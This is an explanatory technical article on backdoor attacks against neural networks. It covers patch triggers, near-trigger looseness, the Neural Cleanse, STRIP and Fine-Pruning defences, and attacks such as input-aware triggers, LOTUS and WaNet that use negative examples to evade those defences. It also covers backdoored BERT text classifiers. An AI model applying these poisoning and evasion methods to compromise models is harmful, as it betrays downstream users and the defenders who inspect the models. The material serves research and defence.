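# Training backdoored networks to ignore near-copies of their trigger

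## Why a backdoored network also fires on imitations of its trigger

A backdoor attack, also called a trojan attack, tampers with a neural network's training so that the finished model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input carries a secret pattern, the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a faint picture laid over a photograph or a phrase in a text. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from other forms of data poisoning because the attacker has to act twice, first on the training process and then after deployment, by putting the trigger on an input. The first step can be easy because large models need more data than anyone can check by hand, so developers gather it from the open web or from anonymous contributors. Many users also leave training to a cloud provider or download a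 model that a stranger has trained.

Although their makers did not intend it, most backdoored networks also misbehave on a near-trigger, an input change that resembles the trigger but isn't identical to it, such as part of the sticker or the same pattern at lower contrast. A defender can therefore expose the backdoor by finding any near-trigger that works. To prevent this, some attacks add negative examples to the training set, which are inputs that carry a near-trigger (or in some designs the trigger itself) and keep their true label. These examples should work because they settle cases that ordinary poisoned data leave undecided.

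### The patch attack

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They began with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network that classified them with 99.5% accuracy. They picked training images at random, made copies with a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner (a single pixel in one version), gave the copies a label of their own choosing, and trained the network on the enlarged set. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the labels. With $D$ for the clean images, $D_t$ for the images chosen for stamping, $T(x)$ for image $x$ with the patch on it and $y_t$ for the attacker's label, the poisoned training set gives the loss

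$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(F(x), y) \;+\; \sum_{x \in D_t} \ell(F(T(x)), y_t).$$

The easiest way to lower the second sum is to detect the one feature that all the stamped images share, so the network learns to assign the target class to images with the patch. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of stamped images did not get the attacker's label.

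Three quantities describe such a result. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, here above 99.9%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and it has to stay high because a buyer who tests the model on held-out images would otherwise reject it. The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. Gu and colleagues report success with 10% of the set stamped, but much less can suffice. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) stamped 600 of 50,000 MNIST images, or 1.2%, and reached an attack success rate of 99.86%.

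What else an attacker can do depends on access. A data-only attacker can alter the training data but not the training procedure. A training-control attacker trains the model, and so can also add loss terms, change the learning rate or edit weights directly. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) matches these two cases to two kinds of victim. Someone who bought or scraped poisoned data can screen it for suspicious examples, while someone who received a finished model has only the model and perhaps a small clean dataset to test it with. The patch attack requires only data access, although Gu and colleagues assumed a training-control attacker and in some runs had to change the step size or batch size before training converged.

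BadNets explains why the attack is possible by imagining an attacker who builds a second network next to the honest one. The second network would only detect the trigger, and a final layer would switch to the attacker's output whenever it found one. In practice the user fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add parts, and poisoned training has to fit the detector into the existing weights. The gate is the network's learned internal decision about whether the trigger is present.

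In a detector for American road signs backdoored with a sticker-sized trigger, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The neurons were in the last convolutional layer, the final layer that scans the image for local features. They then multiplied the input weights of these neurons by twenty and retrained the network's fully connected layers on Swedish signs. Without the scaling, the Swedish network classified 61.6% of triggered images and 74.9% of clean images correctly. With it, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones. The neurons therefore produce much of the backdoor's effect, though they are not completely inactive on clean images.

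The same study gave early evidence that a backdoor can respond to more than its exact trigger, which the researchers counted as a success. They had made the stamped training images by pasting the sticker on digitally, scaled to the size of the sign but not corrected for the angle of view. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence, even though a paper square in daylight differs from the pattern in the training set. A backdoor has to tolerate this kind of variation to work with physical objects, and Qiu and colleagues argue that designers of triggers chose strong, simple patterns partly for that reason.

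### How much of the trigger is enough

An ordinary poisoned training set doesn't show the network how closely a patch must match the trigger. Clean images contain none of the trigger patch, stamped images contain all of it, and no example lies between. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was dark in every clean image, so that no clean digit would set off the backdoor. The precaution worked, but it also guaranteed that the training set had no counterexamples close to the trigger.

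A toy gate makes the consequence concrete. Take a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, the size that Qiu and colleagues used, and let the gate depend on a single number $s$, the fraction of the 36 pixels present in the image. Let its output be

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w(s - \theta)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold, $w$ is the slope, and the backdoor fires when $g(s)$ exceeds one half. Clean images sit at $s = 0$ and should give "off". Triggered images sit at $s = 1$ and should give "on". Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 classifies this training set perfectly.

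For a linear classifier on linearly separable data, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example on either side. Here that boundary is $\theta = 0.5$, with a margin of 0.5. An imitation with eighteen of the patch's pixels lies exactly on the boundary, and one with nineteen, just over half the patch, fires the backdoor.

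Suppose the attacker adds negative examples, which are images that carry the patch with a random 20% of it masked, each with its true label. They have $s = 0.8$ and should give "off". (A fifth of 36 pixels is 7.2, so a real attacker would mask seven, which barely changes the figures.) The closest opposing examples are now at 0.8 and 1, so the widest-margin threshold moves to 0.9. A patch missing three pixels has $s = 33/36 \approx 0.92$ and still triggers the backdoor, but one missing four has $s = 32/36 \approx 0.89$ and does not. The false trigger rate, which is the share of near-trigger inputs on which the backdoor fires, drops to zero for imitations missing four or more pixels.

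Because the margin has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1, the tight gate needs a slope five times as steep to separate its training examples with the same confidence. Suppose training pushes the output to 0.993 on triggered images and to 0.007 on the nearest "off" examples, which corresponds to $w(s-\theta) = \pm 5$. The loose gate then needs $w = 10$ and the tight one needs $w = 50$. If dirt or a bad camera angle hides three pixels of a genuine trigger, the loose gate's output falls from 0.993 to 0.985, while the tight gate's falls to 0.70. Losing a fourth pixel lowers the tight gate's output to 0.36, and the attack fails. Steeper gates also need larger weights or more finely tuned features, which would probably take more training examples to learn.

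The linear gate is only an illustration, since real networks are not linear gates and have no single number $s$. An imitation can differ from the trigger in colour, position, brightness or contrast as well as in the count of pixels, and training on masked patches could in principle leave a network that ignores triggers with missing pixels but still fires on dimmed ones. The gate does capture the structure of the problem, in which the attacker's examples fix the response at a few points and the training procedure determines it everywhere in between.

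Measurements on real networks suggest that backdoors often fire on altered versions of their trigger. Qiu and colleagues score how far a trigger can change before the backdoor stops firing, on a scale where 0% means that almost any alteration still works. Ordinary patch backdoors scored 0% on two of their three image datasets and 34% on the third. An earlier defence that tried to reconstruct unknown triggers gave more direct evidence.

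### Searching for the trigger: Neural Cleanse

The defence is the work of Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, and its method is trigger inversion: a search by optimisation for a small input change that sends all inputs to one class. The defender needs the model, some correctly labelled clean images and computing power, and needs no idea of what the trigger looks like. For each class $t$ in turn, the search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose entries between 0 and 1 set how strongly the pattern overwrites each pixel, to solve

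$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(t,\, F((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images $x$. The first term pulls every image into class $t$. The second penalises the total size of the mask, and the procedure tunes $\lambda$ as it goes so that the change still works on more than 99% of images. For an honest class the smallest universal change tends to be large, because it has to paint something like the features of that class over any picture. For the attacker's target class there is a shortcut, and the smallest change can be no bigger than the trigger.

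The result is one mask size per class. A class's anomaly index is the distance between its mask size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the median of those distances). The factor 1.4826 puts the deviation on the scale of a standard deviation. The test marks a class as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. If the median size were 60 and the median absolute deviation 8, a class with a mask of size 20 would score $40/(1.4826 \times 8) \approx 3.4$.

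Wang and colleagues tested this on six backdoored models, four of them made with the patch attack. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. In a face recogniser with 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Wang and colleagues play this down, arguing that those classes really were easier to reach than the rest. On a model of that size, the search took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, until they cut it to 1.3 hours by dropping unpromising classes early.

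The recovered triggers help show how loosely a backdoored network recognizes its trigger. Their success rates were above 97.5%, slightly higher than those of the original triggers, and every one was smaller than the attacker's pattern.

| Model | Mask size of original trigger | Mask size of recovered trigger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
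| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

The last two rows come from a different attack, which designs the trigger to strongly activate particular neurons. There the recovered pattern appeared in a different part of the image from the original trigger. In the patch models it was in the right place, but on colour images many of its pixels were not white, although the original's were. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes redundant pixels. The second explanation also depends on the backdoor accepting inexact triggers, since a pixel is redundant only if the backdoor fires without it. The table does not give a false trigger rate, because the search picks the smallest effective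 imitation it can find, and a random imitation of the same size might do much worse.

Even a perfectly tight gate is not safe from inversion by definition, because the trigger itself always solves the optimisation problem, so a small solution exists however strict the gate is. Tightening the gate makes a solution harder to find by removing most of the thousands of working variants that surround the trigger under a loose gate. The toy gate cannot show this difficulty, since its internal score $w(s-\theta)$ rises steadily with $s$ whatever the slope. A deep network's score is not guaranteed to do so, and an attacker who tightens the gate is relying on the search failing to find a solution.

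### Overlaying other images: STRIP

STRIP, a method by Gao and colleagues, tests inputs as they arrive and does not try to reconstruct anything. It blends an incoming image with each of $N$ clean images drawn at random and runs the blends through the model. If the incoming image is clean, the predictions vary, because a classifier responds differently to a handwritten 8 mixed with a 5 than to an 8 mixed with a 0. If the image carries a trigger, the trigger survives the blending and the model predicts the target class for every blend. In their example the target is 7, and the model classifies an 8 with a white square in the corner as a 7 whichever digit is blended with it.

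STRIP measures scatter by entropy, which for a blended image with predicted probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_M$ over the $M$ classes is $-\sum_i y_i \log_2 y_i$. Entropy is near zero when the model is sure of one class. STRIP averages it over the $N$ blends and raises an alarm when the average falls below a boundary. The defender has no triggered images to calibrate with, so they fit a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and set the boundary at, say, its lowest 1%, accepting a 1% false-alarm rate.

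With 100 blends per input, that setting missed 1.85% of images with the small square on MNIST, and allowing 3% false alarms reduced the misses to 0.75%. It missed none on the traffic signs or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, while the highest of any triggered image was about 0.000000008.

STRIP depends on looseness even more clearly than inversion does. Blending another picture into an image alters the patch, so each blend carries only a near-trigger, and the test works because the backdoor fires anyway. Gao and colleagues also tried triggers that were up to 90% transparent, and STRIP still missed only 0.10% of triggered images at a 0.5% false alarm rate. They concede that STRIP may fail against a trigger that works only on images of certain classes. When they tried one, the entropies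 of triggered and clean images still differed, but a defender without triggered samples would not know where to set the threshold.

### Removing silent neurons: Fine-Pruning

The third defence deletes the neurons that make up the gate and does not use near-triggers. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) starts from the observation in the patch attack that some neurons respond to the trigger but stay dormant on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons one by one, least active first, until clean accuracy drops too far. Liu and colleagues saw three phases. The first deletions remove neurons that nothing activates, and the network's behaviour does not change. The next remove neurons that only the trigger activates, and the backdoor stops working while clean accuracy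 holds. Later deletions remove neurons that the network uses for clean inputs. In their three test cases, the backdoor stopped working once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted.

Fine-tuning alone, which means retraining the network on clean data, often fails to remove a backdoor. A neuron that is silent on every clean image receives no gradient from those images, so its weights stay as the attacker left them. In a network that recognised spoken digits, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate only from 77% to 43.5%, while pruning first and then fine-tuning cut it to 2%. For road signs, the rate was 99.1% with no defence, 92.1% after fine-tuning and 28.8% after both. The road-sign attack was harder to defend against because it aimed at no particular class, so any wrong label counted as a success.

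An attacker who controls training can get around pruning. Liu and colleagues pruned a network, trained the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restored the deleted neurons as decoys. Clean and triggered inputs then ran through the same neurons, so pruning alone removed only the decoys. Fine-tuning becomes effective against this attack because the neurons that hold the backdoor now receive gradients from clean images. Combining pruning with fine-tuning cut the speech attack's success rate from 78% to 0%. However, Wang and colleagues report that pruning quickly damaged ordinary performance on their own traffic-sign model.

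The toy gate does not establish whether negative examples help against Fine-Pruning. A neuron with a strict threshold could be just as inactive on clean images as one with a loose threshold, and pruning would remove both.

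## Triggers that work on one image only: the input-aware dynamic attack

However strictly a patch backdoor ignores near-copies of its trigger, a search for the trigger can in principle succeed, because one small pattern works on every image. To avoid relying on such a pattern, Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained the classifier alongside a generator, a network that takes an image and produces a trigger for that image alone. Pasting the trigger on a different image should have no effect. The near-triggers in this design are therefore intact triggers on the wrong image rather than damaged copies. The attacker must control training, since the generator and the classifier learn together.

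### Two conditions on the generator

A trigger $t$ is again a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$, and pasting it on image $x$ gives $B(x,t) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$. Write $g(x)$ for the trigger that the generator makes for $x$, and $f$ for the classifier. Nguyen and Tran call an attack input-aware if the trigger is a function of the clean image, and strict if it also meets two conditions. Diversity requires some constant $\epsilon > 0$ such that, for every pair of different images,

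$$\frac{\|g(x_i) - g(x_j)\|}{\|x_i - x_j\|} > \epsilon.$$

Non-reusability requires that a trigger made for one image leave the label of any other image alone:

$$f(B(x_i, g(x_j))) = y_i \quad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

(The printed formula has $g(x_i)$ where $g(x_j)$ belongs, an evident slip, since it would forbid the backdoor itself.)

Requiring diverse triggers stops the generator from drawing much the same thing on every image, but it does not guarantee non-reusability. For example, the generator could draw a differently shaped red squiggle on each image while the classifier reacts to any red squiggle. The triggers would be diverse, but each would work on any image. Nguyen and Tran therefore needed separate training signals for diversity and non-reusability.

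### Cross-trigger mode

Ordinary backdoor training has a clean mode, in which the network learns to classify untouched images, and an attack mode, in which it learns to give triggered images the attacker's label $c$. Nguyen and Tran added a cross-trigger mode. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure picks a different image $x'$ at random, makes the trigger for $x'$, pastes it on $x$, and keeps the label $y$. The classification loss draws one of the three modes for each image:

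$$\mathcal{L}_{cla} = \sum_{(x,y)} \begin{cases} \ell(f(B(x,g(x))),\, c) & \text{with probability } \rho_b \\ \ell(f(B(x,g(x'))),\, y) & \text{with probability } \rho_c \\ \ell(f(x),\, y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They set both probabilities to 0.1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch (a full pass over the data) contains about 5,000 attack images, 5,000 cross-trigger images and 40,000 clean ones. Their target class was "airplane". A picture of a frog gets the label "frog" in clean mode, "airplane" when it carries its own trigger, and "frog" again when it carries the trigger made for a picture of a truck. About 500 of the 5,000 cross-trigger images are airplanes, and the network learns little from them because the correct label is "airplane" whether or not the trigger activates the backdoor.

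The draws are fresh in every epoch, and the models took about 600 epochs to converge, so an average image appears about 60 times with its own trigger, 60 times with another image's and 480 times clean. Training covers roughly 3 million of the 2.5 billion possible mismatched pairs. The network can't learn the pairs one by one, so it has to find a general rule for whether a trigger belongs to the image under it.

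A gate cannot implement that rule by adding up separate evidence from the image and the trigger. Consider two images, A and B, each with its own trigger. Let $u$ be $+1$ for image A and $-1$ for image B, and let $v$ be $+1$ for A's trigger and $-1$ for B's. The backdoor should fire when $u$ and $v$ agree. Suppose the gate fires when the score $\alpha u + \beta v + \gamma$ is positive. The two matching cases require $\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0$ and $-\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0$, which add up to $\gamma > 0$. The two mismatched cases require $\alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0$ and $-\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0$, which add up to $\gamma < 0$. No weights satisfy all four. The input-aware gate therefore has to compute an interaction between trigger and content, whereas an attacker who uses masked patches as negative examples only has to move a threshold, as in the toy gate.

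### The diversity loss

A second term keeps the generator from producing one trigger for everything:

$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|g(x) - g(x')\|}.$$

For two images at distance 10, the diversity term is 2 if their triggers are 5 apart, 10 if they are 1 apart, and 100 if they are 0.1 apart. The penalty grows without limit as the triggers converge, and it is larger for images that look less alike. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{cla} + \lambda_{div}\mathcal{L}_{div}$, with $\lambda_{div} = 1$ in the experiments. The diversity term does not involve the classifier, so it updates only the generator. The classification loss updates both the generator and the classifier, which lets the generator learn patterns that the classifier can match to their images.

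Nguyen and Tran split the generator into two networks, one that produces the mask and one that produces the pattern. They trained the mask network first, for 25 epochs, and froze it to keep training stable. They then trained the pattern network jointly with the classifier.

### Accuracy in the three tests

Each mode has its own test on unseen images. Attack accuracy is the attack success rate, and cross-trigger accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly when given another image's trigger.

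| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Cross-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

The attack accuracies are more notable because the classifier had not seen the test images or their triggers before. Non-reusability holds less well. On CIFAR-10 the network misclassified 11.84% of images that carried a trigger made for another image, against 5.35% of clean images, a difference of about 6.5 percentage points. Nguyen and Tran do not break the errors down by predicted class, and some may be ordinary confusions caused by a pattern lying over the picture. The false trigger rate is therefore probably below 12%, but the strict definition of non-reusability requires it to be zero, and it isn't.

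The input-aware dynamic attack also has an all-to-all version, in which the network should classify a triggered image of class $y$ as class $y+1$. In this version, attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.16%, while cross-trigger accuracy stayed about the same, at 89.40%.

### Against the three defences

Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models anomaly indices below its threshold of 2 on all three datasets. There may be no small change that triggers an input-aware backdoor on every image, so Neural Cleanse's search for one can fail even if its optimiser works perfectly.

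STRIP's blending changes the image content that the trigger has to match, so the backdoor no longer activates and the predictions vary. The prediction entropies for triggered images covered a range similar to that of a clean model.

To test Fine-Pruning, Nguyen and Tran plotted clean and attack accuracy against the number of neurons removed. Clean accuracy was never substantially higher than attack accuracy, so pruning enough to weaken the backdoor also ruined the classifier. They tested only the pruning half of the defence. When Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2024) included fine-tuning in *LOTUS*, the defence almost completely removed this backdoor.

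Nguyen and Tran also tested their models with mode connectivity and Grad-CAM. Mode connectivity joins two tampered models by a curve through weight space, tunes the curve on a few clean images, and uses a model from partway along it. The error on triggered images stayed close to the error on clean ones, with a largest gap of 20 points. Grad-CAM highlights the image regions behind a prediction. In an ordinary patch attack it highlights the patch, but on the input-aware models the highlighted area spread over the picture, which fits a backdoor that depends on the image's content as much as on the trigger pattern.

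All these defences predate the attack, and most of them assume a universal trigger. Later detectors also targeted image-specific triggers. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) presents one such detector and tests it on this attack.

### Taking the parts away

When Nguyen and Tran left out cross-trigger mode but kept the diversity loss, clean and attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not change, but cross-trigger accuracy fell to about 10%. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so a network that assigns every image to one class would also score 10%. Nearly any trigger now worked on nearly any image, as in the red squiggle example, although the triggers still differed from each other. Neural Cleanse detected this model with an anomaly index of 9.43. This is the study's most direct evidence that the negative examples, rather than the variety of the triggers, defeat trigger inversion.

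Leaving out the diversity loss had a worse effect. The generator produced the same pattern $t$ for every image, which made an attack example and a cross-trigger example of the same picture identical inputs with different labels. Clean, attack and cross-trigger accuracy all stayed at 10%. The arithmetic shows why no classifier can satisfy such data. If $B(x,t)$ has the label $c$ half of the time and $y$ the other half, and the network predicts $c$ with probability $q$ and $y$ with probability $1-q$, the average loss is

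$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Changing the proportions doesn't help the attacker. With three cross-trigger examples for every attack example, the best $q$ is one quarter and the backdoor never fires. With the opposite ratio it fires on every image, and the attack is an ordinary patch backdoor again.

The contradiction affects only the fifth of the data that carries a trigger. In principle, a network could split its prediction on those images and still classify the clean ones correctly, so the collapse of clean accuracy must have another cause as well, perhaps an instability in training the two networks together. Nguyen and Tran do not investigate this. Their result does show that, in general, something in the input must distinguish negative examples from positive ones. The trigger pattern can be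 the same if the underlying image differs, as in the working attack, where the truck's trigger appears on the truck with the label "airplane" and on the frog with the label "frog".

With both parts removed, the model converged and behaved like a BadNets model.

The researchers also varied the attack and cross-trigger probabilities, each between 0.025 and 0.5, on CIFAR-10. Raising the cross-trigger probability lifted cross-trigger accuracy from about 80% to 93%. It was 10% with no cross-trigger examples, so adding the first 2.5% of images, or 1,250 per epoch, helped far more than any later increase. Raising the attack probability brought attack accuracy close to 100% and, to their surprise, also improved cross-trigger accuracy. Possibly the network learns what a match is from both kinds of example, so more matching pairs also help it recognise a mismatch.

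### Tied to an image, but tolerant of damage

The attack still worked after simple image processing, even though each trigger has to fit its own image. Nguyen and Tran tested this by smoothing the CIFAR-10 images and by reducing their colour depth. Smoothing over a window of 3 pixels cut clean accuracy from 94.65% to 69.30%, and a window of 5 cut it to 35.24%, but attack accuracy stayed at 99.6% or above. With colours reduced to 3 bits, attack accuracy was 98.76%. At 1 bit it was 89.94%, while clean accuracy was 22.87%.

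The all-to-all model makes it unlikely that these figures arise only because the network calls any badly distorted picture an airplane. In that model, the attacker's label depends on the true class, so no single default answer can score well. After smoothing with the smaller window, 68.37% of clean images still got the correct label and 66.63% of triggered images got the next one. The gate still separated triggered images from clean ones, and the attack lost accuracy only because the network recognised fewer of the objects.

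Cross-trigger training explains the tolerance. Every negative example carries a complete trigger from another image, and none carries a blurred, dimmed or partly hidden copy of the image's own trigger. The training data therefore don't determine how the network responds to such copies, just as ordinary poisoned data don't for a patch. The network can learn to reject triggers from other images and still respond to inexact copies of the right one. Qiu and colleagues use "exclusivity" only for the rejection of inexact copies, and they argue that designers of sophisticated triggers often overlook it.

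### Image-specific triggers without negative examples

Triggers can also be made to fail on other images without cross-trigger mode. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) did this with a data-only attacker and no negative examples. They marked an image visibly, for instance by colouring its edges dark red, and passed it through an autoencoder, a network they trained to turn marked images back into clean ones. The result looks almost like the original but retains faint traces of the marking. With 10% of the training set altered in this way, the attack success rate was above 99.8%. When they added the trigger from one image to another, the backdoor fired at most 1.52% of the time, far less than you would expect from Nguyen and Tran's ablation.

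The two results are compatible if the classifier has simply learned to detect the autoencoder's processing, which every poisoned image in this attack has gone through. In that case, copying the autoencoder's changes from one image to another wouldn't reproduce the processing, so the backdoor wouldn't activate. Each trigger would work only on its own image, but running any image through the autoencoder would activate the backdoor. A low rate of transfer between images therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has learned to match triggers to content.

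### Input-unique triggers in text

Cross-trigger training carried over to text classifiers almost unchanged. In *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-2 as the generator. It reads a text and writes the next sentence, which is the trigger. The classifier was BERT, a language model that they retrained for each task. It changes its label for a film review that complains of "not much of anything" from negative to positive when the generated sentence "No one is going to stop" follows the review. Their loss adds a cross-trigger term to the usual clean and attack terms. In this term, a text carries the sentence written for another text and keeps its label. Another term keeps the generator close to the original GPT-2 so that the sentences remain fluent. They credit the cross-trigger strategy to Nguyen and Tran.

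They trained the attack with and without the cross-trigger term on news topics (AG's News), film reviews (SST-2) and offensive posts (OLID). They also translated the triggered texts into Chinese and back, a defence that rewords a trigger sentence. Each table cell gives the figure without cross-trigger training first, then the figure with it.

| Dataset | Cross-trigger accuracy | Attack success rate | Attack success after back-translation |
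|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 44.77% / 91.29% | 97.83% / 94.32% | 94.27% / 80.23% |
| SST-2 | 52.49% / 88.90% | 99.45% / 93.79% | 99.23% / 83.47% |
| OLID | 75.93% / 82.12% | 99.06% / 94.16% | 98.21% / 83.75% |

The 52% on SST-2 is close to what a trigger that works on every input would score, since the dataset has two classes. Cross-trigger training raises the score to 89%, slightly above the model's accuracy on clean reviews. The small gain on OLID is misleading because most posts there are offensive and "offensive" is the target class, so even a fixed trigger word scored 71.94%.

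The gain comes with a loss of three to six points of attack success and makes the attack more fragile. Back-translation lowered attack success by at most 3.6 points without negative examples and by 10 to 14 points with them. A gate that compares a sentence with its context evidently depends on wording that translation disturbs, whereas a gate that accepts any generated sentence does not. By contrast, the match survived in the smoothed images, which suggests that tolerance to damage depends on what the network uses to recognise a match.

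### LOTUS: one trigger for each part of a class

Cheng and colleagues used mismatched triggers with groups of images instead of single images, and found that these were not enough. Their attack, LOTUS, targets one victim class and divides its images into partitions, usually four. They cluster the images by features from a pretrained network, then train a separate classifier to assign new images to the clusters. Each partition has its own coloured patch, which should work only on images from that partition. Like Nguyen and Tran, they assume that the attacker controls training.

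Ordinary poisoning did not teach the network to tie each patch to its own partition. On CIFAR-10, every patch and every combination of patches worked on every partition at least 92% of the time. The researchers then added training images that carried the wrong partition's patch but kept their true label. They call this adversarial poisoning, and it is cross-trigger mode applied to groups of images. After this change, single wrong patches worked 18.95% of the time, but combinations of patches still worked 73.88% of the time.

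Cheng and colleagues explain this with a conjecture that the network labels an unfamiliar combination of patches according to the largest subsets of it seen in training. Suppose an image from partition 1 carries patches 1, 2 and 3, and the network has seen only single patches on that partition. Patch 1 came with the target label and the other two with the true label, so the labels conflict. The target label tends to win, because the network can already recognize a cat without the patch and can treat a wrong patch on it as noise. The researchers therefore added training images that carry the right patch and one wrong patch, with the true label. The largest familiar subsets are now the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which both have the true label, so the conflict disappears. They cannot prove the conjecture, but the experimental result is consistent with it.

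| Training data for the victim class | Attack success rate | Single wrong patches that fire | Combinations that fire | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches only | 98.80% | 97.86% | 97.88% | 5.338 |
| Plus single wrong patches | 94.20% | 18.95% | 73.88% | 2.161 |
| Plus pairs | 91.40% | 14.15% | 0.02% | 1.156 |

Using only singles and pairs also reduces the number of kinds of negative example. With $n$ partitions, each partition needs $2n - 2$ kinds, compared with $2^n - 2$ to cover every wrong combination. That is 6 instead of 14 for four partitions, and 22 instead of 4,094 for twelve. The scheme is still weakest against single wrong patches, probably because the network can reject a combination by noticing a second patch but has to identify the partition to reject a single patch.

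Attack success again fell as triggers became stricter, by seven points between the first row and the last. Giving the negative examples slightly less weight restored it to 98.20% but made the backdoor easier to remove. After a later pruning defence, adversarial neuron pruning, 27.97% of attacks still worked, against 34.90% at full weight. Attack success was also lower with less data, at 93.90% with 1,000 images per partition and 81.10% with 100.

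Unlike a trigger in the input-aware attack, a LOTUS patch works on every image in its partition, which matters to a defender. Cheng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse separately on each true partition and got an index above 2 for three of the four and 1.985 for the other. When they guessed the partitions by clustering the images or the network's internal features, no index exceeded 1.4.

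## Noise mode in WaNet, the image-warping attack

In the input-aware attack, each image has its own trigger, so another image's trigger can serve as a negative example. A year later, *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) went back to a single trigger for all images and needed a different kind of near-trigger. Its trigger slightly distorts the whole image, as if the image were printed on rubber and stretched a little in several directions. The negative examples carry a roughened version of the same distortion and keep their true labels. Nguyen and Tran call this part of the training noise mode.

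WaNet distorts images because people easily notice added content such as patches or stripes but are bad at noticing small changes of shape. To test this, 40 people who had been told how the attack works sorted 25 traffic signs and 25 triggered copies into genuine and altered. They misjudged 28.0% of the images when the trigger was the warp, and at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. On the warped copies alone they were wrong 38.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

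### Building the warping field

The trigger is a warping field $M$, which gives each pixel of the new image a horizontal and a vertical offset to the point in the original where it gets its colour. If that point falls between pixels, the colour is a weighted average of the nearest ones (bilinear interpolation). For example, a point three tenths of the way from a black pixel (0) to a white one (1) gets the value 0.3. A warp therefore moves shapes slightly and blurs fine detail wherever the displacement is not a whole number of pixels.

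The procedure starts from a grid of $k \times k$ control points spread evenly over the image, with two random numbers between $-1$ and 1 for each point. It divides all these numbers by their mean absolute value and multiplies them by a strength $s$:

$$P = \psi(\mathrm{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)) \times s, \qquad \psi(A) = \frac{A}{\text{mean of } |a_i|}.$$

Suppose the draws were 0.8, −0.2, 0.6 and −0.4. Their mean absolute value is 0.5, so normalisation doubles them, and a strength of $s = 0.5$ halves them again. Normalisation ensures that the mean absolute displacement at the control points always equals $s$, whatever the size of the draws. Bicubic interpolation, written $\uparrow$, then fits smooth curves through the control points to give displacements for all the other pixels. A final clipping step $\phi$ keeps the sampling points inside the image, since points outside it would leave a suspicious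 black edge. The resulting field is $M = \phi(\uparrow P)$.

The attacker draws $M$ once and uses it for every triggered image. The main experiments used $k = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, so 32 random numbers define the trigger. Nguyen and Tran add $M$ to a grid of sampling positions before rescaling, which suggests that displacements are measured in pixels and average half a pixel in each direction at a control point. Attack success fell with a much weaker field or a smaller grid, because the network treated the few warped images as clean ones with wrong labels.

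WaNet rules out rotation, scaling and changes of perspective as triggers. A photographer's movement produces the same changes, so an ordinary photograph could look the same as a triggered one.

### The three-way training rule

Each training image $x$ with label $y$ goes into one of three modes at random:

$$(x,y) \mapsto \begin{cases} (x,\; y) & \text{with probability } 1-\rho_a-\rho_n \\ (\mathcal{W}(x, M),\; c(y)) & \text{with probability } \rho_a \\ (\mathcal{W}(x, M + \mathrm{rand}_{[-1,1]}(h,w,2)),\; y) & \text{with probability } \rho_n. \end{cases}$$

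Here $\mathcal{W}(x,M)$ is the image warped by $M$, $c(y)$ is the attacker's label, and $h$ and $w$ are the image's height and width. The text describes the added noise as Gaussian, but the printed formula draws uniform values between $-1$ and 1. Gaussian noise would occasionally displace a pixel much further than uniform noise can. The calculations here use the uniform noise in the formula.

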